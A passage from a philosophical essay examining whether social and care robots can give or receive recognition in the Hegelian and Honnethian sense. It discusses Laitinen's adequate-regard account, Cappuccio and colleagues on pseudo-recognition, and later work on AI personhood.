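The 2019 verdict is compatible with the 2016 claim that robots can send real recognitive messages, if that claim is given its stronger reading. When the robot passes on the nurse's congratulations, a human caregiver is taking part, and Laitinen and colleagues say that robot-assisted and teleoperated care do not face the same worry about recognition. The weaker reading fits badly with the verdict, which is that robot-based care lacks real communication as well as real recognition. If a robot on its own can't really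 communicate, it is hard to see how its "I'm proud of you" could be a real message. This is an interpretation, since the 2019 paper doesn't discuss the claim about messages.

Having a person involved doesn't guarantee recognition either. A malfunctioning robot can take up so much of a nurse's attention that she hardly looks at the patient. A nurse operating a robot remotely may miss things she would notice in the room, such as the smell of an apartment. Laitinen and colleagues describe a pilot study in which nurses used a telepresence robot with a stethoscope for health checks. The older adults felt as if the nurse were there, but the nurses were frustrated that they couldn't touch their patients.

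Laitinen and colleagues classify the lack of recognition in robot-based care as neglect, a failure to provide something good, rather than a violation of dignity. How much it matters therefore depends on what else a person has. If the mechanic's family and friends amply meet her need for contact, the machine's lack of regard for her as it washes her hair may not matter much. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who writes on robot ethics, imagines the opposite case, an old woman who has had no human visitors for days and tells her robot seal that it gives her life some meaning. The reply in the 2019 paper is that, without robots, she might be just as lonely while a busy nurse rushed in with her tray. This is fair as a point about care homes, but it shows only that a robot may be no worse than neglect by people.

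#### Being useful to a robot

Retirement took away the mechanic's main way of being useful to others, and chatbots usually do little to replace it. In *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, UBC Psychology quotes a researcher, Li, as saying that when you talk to a chatbot, "you never have the chance to give something back".

Alice, the robot that asks older people for small favours, offers that chance, but it is doubtful whether being useful to Alice counts. If the mechanic opens a window because Alice asked, Alice doesn't benefit, since she doesn't need the air. If a nurse has Alice ask on behalf of a neighbour who finds the room stuffy, the mechanic has helped somebody who can thank her. Laitinen and colleagues likewise prefer activation by people and robots together to activation by robots alone. They also suggest contributions with more obvious beneficiaries. A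 resident who can direct an assistive robot could use it to help other residents, and older people could train robots to deal with the problems of old age.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents*, tested how helping a machine affects the helper. Their experiment had 295 adults and a text-based agent called Chati, which told most of them that it was developing a messaging app and asked for their opinions. A control group skipped this part. Loneliness fell by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale among the helpers and by 0.16 in the control group. Self-esteem rose by 0.04 among the helpers and fell by 0.02 in the control group, a difference that was not significant. When Chati explained how people's answers would improve the app, their mood improved but their self-esteem didn't.

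Being free to refuse made some difference. Self-esteem rose by 0.11 among people whom Chati told they could skip the task, and fell by 0.02 among those it required to help. But Zhu and colleagues dropped 93 people who declined to help, so the voluntary group included only people willing to do so. Its gain was also not significantly larger than the control group's change. Helping an AI seems to provide company more readily than self-esteem. The messaging app was also apparently just a cover story, so the helpers were in much the same position as someone who opens a window for Alice.

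#### Paro and remembered habits

Paro, the robotic seal, can't praise anyone in words. In the nursing homes that Laitinen and colleagues describe, residents with dementia wanted to look after it, and caregivers valued this because it gave residents a sense of agency, rather than leaving them only to receive care. Paro also appears to help residents start interacting with therapists, caregivers and each other. Since these people can recognize a resident, Paro may do more for recognition by bringing them together than by its own behavior. Spoken messages from a robot are riskier for people with dementia, though. A resident who can't distinguish a robot saying it is proud of her from a nurse congratulating her can't give the robot's words less weight, so her caregivers have to make sure that somebody means what the robot tells her.

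Care homes also fail people by treating everyone alike, which Laitinen and colleagues count as misrecognition and attribute partly to hurried staff and high turnover. *Ten forms of recognition and misrecognition in long-term care for older people* (2018) includes recognition of one's singularity among older people's needs. A robot could help by remembering that Ann uses an asthma inhaler in the evenings, or that Ella drinks only from a glass. Bringing Ella a glass responds fittingly to something about her, and it is certainly better than a mug from a nurse who has never met her. But the robot has only stored a preference, and the recognition came from whoever noticed it and thought it worth recording.

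Robots also wouldn't mind unpleasant residents, and they have no favourites. This helps where staff avoid difficult people, but it shows how far robots are from meeting the need for love, which Laitinen and colleagues describe as attachment to one irreplaceable person. They suggest that a robot could work as a nurse's partner and remind her of such details. That would probably do more for Ella than if the robot brought the glass itself, because the nurse can get to know her.

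## Must recognition be mutual, or can it run one way between people and robots?

Suppose Ella's dementia gets so bad that she no longer knows what a nurse is. The nurse still brings her a glass instead of a mug, because she knows Ella and thinks her preferences count. Most people would say that the nurse recognizes Ella, even though Ella can't recognize her. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mutuality has always been at the core of the concept of recognition. On the mutuality account, Ella receives no recognition, because she no longer accepts anyone as a judge.

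Recognition could run one way from a person to a robot that has no regard for her, or from a robot to a person who thinks of it as an appliance. The two editors of a special issue of *Philosophy and Technology* on social robots and recognition raised both possibilities in their call for papers, which closed in June 2018. They also asked whether a robot that only simulates the ability to recognize people can still give them genuine feelings of recognition. One of them, Marco Nørskov, had co-edited the volume that contains Laitinen's 2016 paper.

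### Pseudo-recognition with real effects

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, argue that a simulation is enough to matter morally. Dolores is a robot in the television series *Westworld*, where people torture robots for entertainment. Two of their premises cite Laitinen's work from 2016. The first is that social robots form complex but imperfect relationships of recognition with their users, and the second is that validation by others builds self-esteem. Their conclusion, that people should give robots moral consideration, is their own.

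Their argument starts from virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses and builds. Someone who enjoys tormenting a robot shows a defect of character and makes that defect worse, whether or not the robot feels anything. They don't want rights for robots. Existing robots aren't sentient, and people who become attached to one still wouldn't put its preservation ahead of a human being's rights.

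The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had objected that arguments of this kind don't explain why robots should count when other advanced machines don't. Cappuccio and colleagues explain the difference in terms of recognition. Engineers design social robots to draw social responses from people and to respond in turn, so the user treats the robot as a partner and it appears to do the same to her. This is pseudo-recognition, because the robot simulates its part without understanding or feeling it, but the user's part is real, as when the mechanic gets angry and shouts at her exercise robot. If she does this every day, it becomes a habit, mostly without her noticing, and she uses the same habits with people. The way she treats the robot therefore shapes her character, which gives her a reason to treat it considerately.

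Cappuccio and colleagues accept that the person does most of the recognizing, but they think she can still develop a vice if she takes an abusive stance toward the robot and finds it rewarding. They argue that this can happen even to a sensible user who knows the difference between a robot and a person, because moral habits form largely without reflection.

These replies work for character, but they show only that one-way relationships have effects, not that those relationships involve recognition. It is also odd to call robots moral patients, a term for things that others can wrong, while holding that mistreating a robot isn't bad for the robot. In one of their own cases, they don't blame a worker who kicks prototype robots to test their balance, since he has never formed a relationship with them. In another, they want parents to be careful when a child has to give up a beloved robot dog,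 and perhaps to hold a funeral. The same model of robot could therefore merit consideration from the child and none from the worker, which suggests that the child's feelings and habits are what need protecting.

Cappuccio and colleagues worry most that owning robots will give people a sense of entitlement. Hegel's master discovers that the bondsman's submission is worthless as recognition. A robot's owner may never discover this, because the robot assures her that she is valued, never questions her and asks for nothing back. Anyone can gain a master's authority by owning a robot, without the wisdom or accountability that people usually expect of someone in charge. Cappuccio and colleagues fear that owners will come to expect the same service from other people. They suspect that robot servants could corrupt an owner even more than human slaves would, since human slaves should at least make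 a master feel questioned.

The danger comes from validation that never depends on what the user does. An exercise robot that corrects a sloppy set gives the mechanic less reason to feel entitled than one that praises everything, so Laitinen's demand that responses fit their object would reduce the risk. It is unclear how large the risk is, and Cappuccio and colleagues admit that the evidence is sparse. They cite research on people's tendency to empathize with robots, and worries among educators and others that commanding Alexa and Siri makes children lazy and spoiled. The research supports their claim that people's responses are real, but it doesn't show that habits learned with a robot carry over to people, which is the step their argument most depends on.

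Cappuccio and colleagues also find a contradiction in the idea of a social robot, since users are supposed to both bond with it and treat it as a disposable tool. Making robots less humanlike would make them unsuitable for much of the work with children, patients and elderly people, while teaching users to respect them could leave users too attached to give them up. They think a solution would probably need a new concept of recognition that allows for both use and care. Adequate regard comes fairly close, because it lets people care for a robot as the kind of thing it is.

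### Soldiers, robots and a cash machine

Nolen Gertz, a philosopher of technology, thinks people can recognize machines in something like Hegel's sense. His *The Master/iSlave Dialectic* (2016) appeared in the same proceedings as Laitinen's paper, so it addresses the question independently. Soldiers name their robots, protect them and even risk their lives to save them. Gertz sees this as illustrating Hegel's claim that to recognize others is to recognize ourselves, and he counts machines among those others.

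In a 2018 article that Juchniewicz discusses at length, Gertz defends this with what he admits is "a seemingly illicit move". At the start of Hegel's struggle for recognition, each party needs another consciousness to learn what it is. Gertz argues that the other need only appear to be conscious, because at this stage each party is projecting its own desires onto the other. He then turns to solidarity, the relationship in which Honneth locates esteem. American soldiers in Iraq called their bomb-disposal robots "buddies" and held funerals for some of them. According to Gertz, the soldiers could see that the robots did the same job they did, which gave them a basis for demanding that the military treat all its members, human or robotic, as worthy of respect rather than replacement.

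Juchniewicz objects that a cash machine does a bank clerk's job, yet hardly anyone would risk their life for one. She thinks that stress, loneliness or respect for equipment that protects soldiers could instead explain why they bond with their robots. Gertz might answer that she should compare the soldier with the clerk, not with the bank's customers, since soldiers work alongside their robots. But a clerk who loses her job to a cash machine seems more likely to resent it than to stand by it, so doing the same job can't be enough to create solidarity.

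Juchniewicz prefers to explain the bond by vulnerability and resistance. People can destroy a robot, but only by using violence, and Rousseau thought that people have a natural aversion to seeing any other being suffer or perish. But people can also break a cash machine, and it resists attack better than most robots do. Juchniewicz takes the idea from Honneth, who was writing about "morally decisive resistance", which makes an attacker realise that the other person has expectations about how people should treat him. A cash machine's steel casing reveals no such expectations. Her explanation may account for why people feel protective towards some machines, but it doesn't show that the machines merit protection.

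Her claim that people can recognize technology doesn't depend on this explanation and is compatible with Laitinen's adequate regard account. But she also writes that technology can "get recognition" from people, which blurs his distinction between recognizing something and successfully giving it recognition. On the natural reading, people can't successfully give recognition to a robot that can't take them as recognizers.

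### Does detecting a need count as recognizing it?

Juchniewicz also argues that technology can recognize people. She relies mainly on Laitinen's 2010 account and cites his 2016 paper only in passing, on how technology helps shape normative relationships. A machine, she says, can recognize that a user's needs must be met without demanding the same for its own needs, such as electricity. She also counts it as misrecognition when a facial recognition system fails to register someone as human.

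This goes further than Laitinen, who denied in 2016 that robots are recognizers. Juchniewicz can reply that Laitinen's 2010 account requires only a response to relevant features. But an automatic door responds to a relevant feature when it opens for someone in a wheelchair, and nobody thinks the door recognizes her, so the required response must involve more than detection.

Laitinen's account of misrecognition suggests that, besides tracking a feature, recognition involves seeing that the feature calls for something, and caring. In the same 2012 paper, he describes recognizers as able to show regard for anything that has value or makes claims on them, a much more general ability than tracking one feature.

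Requiring a recognizer to understand fully why a feature matters would be too strict, though. A two-year-old who brings her crying brother a toy seems to recognize his distress, although she couldn't explain why it matters. A language model can explain this at length, but its explanation doesn't show whether it cares. The child is presumably a recognizer because her brother's crying bothers her. By this standard the exercise robot isn't one, and it is at least doubtful whether any current AI system is.

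Juchniewicz also draws on Waelen, who takes the adequate regard account to imply that only a system's effect on a person's self-development matters, whether or not the person thinks the system can recognize her. Many machines would then count as recognizers, but this view doesn't follow from adequate regard. The colleague who defended the mechanic in a meeting she never heard about had no effect on her self-development, while a machine that flatters everybody might have a large effect on theirs. Such effects help explain why people need recognition, but they don't show whether people have received it.

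The facial recognition example has another problem, which Juchniewicz partly sees when she notes that Honneth would not accept identifying someone as recognition in the normative sense. A system that fails to register a woman's face can still harm her badly. Even if the system is not a recognizer, the woman can complain that it ought to work for her and that the people who installed it didn't check whether it did.

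### Recognition and having a mind

In *Robots and recognition*, an undated conference abstract that doesn't mention Laitinen, Ikäheimo gives a reason to exclude robots from the more demanding kind of recognition. He holds that "purely intersubjective" recognition is fundamental both to sociality and to having a mind, as people know them. Whatever their mental capacities, robots could still be appropriate objects of recognition in other senses, some of them fairly trivial. One example would be a mechanic's appreciation of a well-made machine.

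Ikäheimo says in his 2022 book that being a person has no necessary connection with being human, so robots aren't ruled out by their species. He also takes up the German philosopher J. G. Fichte's idea that human beings develop into free, rational persons only if others "summon" them to be persons, which requires recognition. If so, parents presumably recognize a baby before she can recognize them, and recognition has to start one way before it can become mutual. Summoning works on a child because she grows into someone who can answer. People could try to summon a robot too, but the mechanic could talk to her exercise robot for years without changing it in this way.

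Ikäheimo also distinguishes conditional from unconditional recognition and considers only the unconditional kind genuinely moral. A person who recognizes someone unconditionally does so regardless of how useful she is. A robot that validates its user whatever she does is not recognizing her in this way, because its praise is unconditional only in the sense that it takes no account of her at all.

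Bisconti and Carnevale, in *Alienation and Recognition*, go further and deny that there can be any recognition between people and social robots. They don't cite Laitinen either. They take two conditions for recognition from the tradition since Hegel. The other must be different enough to unsettle a person's point of view, and recognition must be mutual. Designers make robots as familiar as possible, so a robot seems truly other only when it malfunctions or someone uses it in an unforeseen way. A robot also can't return recognition, because it has no desire to be recognized.

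Two friends have to negotiate what their friendship means because either can reject the other's view of it, but with a robot, nothing challenges the user's view of the relationship. Bisconti and Carnevale therefore call the robot a "relational mirror". By alienation they mean that the user meets a displaced part of herself in this mirror and takes it for someone else.

Bisconti and Carnevale define a difference, Δ(y, z), between the sociality that the robot simulates by design (y) and the social meaning that the user finds in it (z). A very clumsy robot causes little alienation because nobody bonds with it. Alienation peaks when a robot is good enough to invite a bond but the user still reads much more into it than is there, and then falls as the difference approaches zero. Their example of the peak, taken from the sociologist Sherry Turkle, is a 76-year-old man who gave a robotic baby doll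 his ex-wife's name, cuddled it and took it for long walks. The curve is a theoretical sketch. They measured neither quantity, and one man's behaviour can't show where the peak lies.

Bisconti and Carnevale's advice that designers should stop users from reading too much into robots is sensible, and Laitinen could accept it. Their claim that no recognition is possible is weaker because it assumes that recognition must be mutual. Without that assumption, a person might still recognize a robot as the machine it is. Calling the robot a "mirror" is also an exaggeration. If the exercise robot tells the mechanic that her last set was sloppy, she learns something that didn't come from her and that she may not want to hear. They are more convincing about the relationship itself, since the robot has no view of it that could challenge hers.

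Like Cappuccio and colleagues, they fear that people who get used to a robot's constant availability, especially children and the elderly, will expect it of other people. But they don't have evidence of this either, so the agreement doesn't make the prediction much more likely.

### Language models and legal persons

In *Geist in the Machine*, Magee (2026) proposes that AI may involve a fourth form of recognition besides love, rights and esteem. The proposal, which doesn't draw on Laitinen, grew out of work on an AI tutor. Hegel-inspired instructions to treat the learner as an autonomous subject improved the tutor's scores by 1.3 to 1.9 standard deviations across three language models. The experiment suggests that a model can produce more of the behaviour people associate with recognition, but it can't show that any person would feel recognized, because language models also played the learners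 and did the scoring.

Magee accepts that recognition in Hegel's sense requires self-consciousness on both sides, so recognition between a person and a machine is an oxymoron. But developers train AI on human culture, and people can find their own heritage in what it produces. Magee calls this "nonconscious recognition", adapting the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles's term "nonconscious cognition". A person knows that the machine isn't conscious, yet feels that something made of her own history is seeing and judging her.

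This resembles Bisconti and Carnevale's mirror, except that it reflects a culture rather than a single user. Its place beside Honneth's three forms of recognition is doubtful. Each of those supports a way of relating to oneself, such as self-esteem, and Magee doesn't name any that nonconscious recognition would support. Finding one's heritage in a machine also seems closer to identifying something familiar than to acknowledging a being with needs, rights or merits.

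In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers, often to solve a practical problem, and can split up as it likes. On their view, whether something is a person depends on the community's collective recognition and not on the thing's own properties, so a person need not have a mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes responsive accounts of recognition from generative ones, on which recognition itself produces reasons for action. Laitinen's adequate regard account is responsive, while Leibo and colleagues' account is strongly generative.

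Leibo and colleagues' examples show that obligations can run both ways even if regard doesn't. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. In Māori legal thought, the river is an ancestor that has already done its part by shaping the lives of the local people, who owe it guardianship in return. In maritime law, the authorities can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for harm it caused, because its owners are often far away and hard to sue. They suggest that an AI agent that keeps running after its owner dies might need responsibilities like the ship's. A family might come to feel that it owes care to an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages.

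If communities make persons by recognizing them, personifying a robot is no longer a category mistake. A society that made care robots persons might be unwise, but it couldn't be wrong about what they are. The same would apply to a society that refused to recognize some human beings as persons, which is much harder to accept. Leibo and colleagues can say that anyone who protests the exclusion is making an emphatic political claim about which obligations should come first. But the protesters would presumably say that the excluded people were persons all along and that society had failed to respond to that fact.

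The pragmatic approach is more useful in the case of the robot that injured the mechanic's shoulder. If the law treated the robot like a ship, she could claim against it directly, without first working out who was at fault. She might get her compensation sooner, although the robot would have no more regard for her than before.
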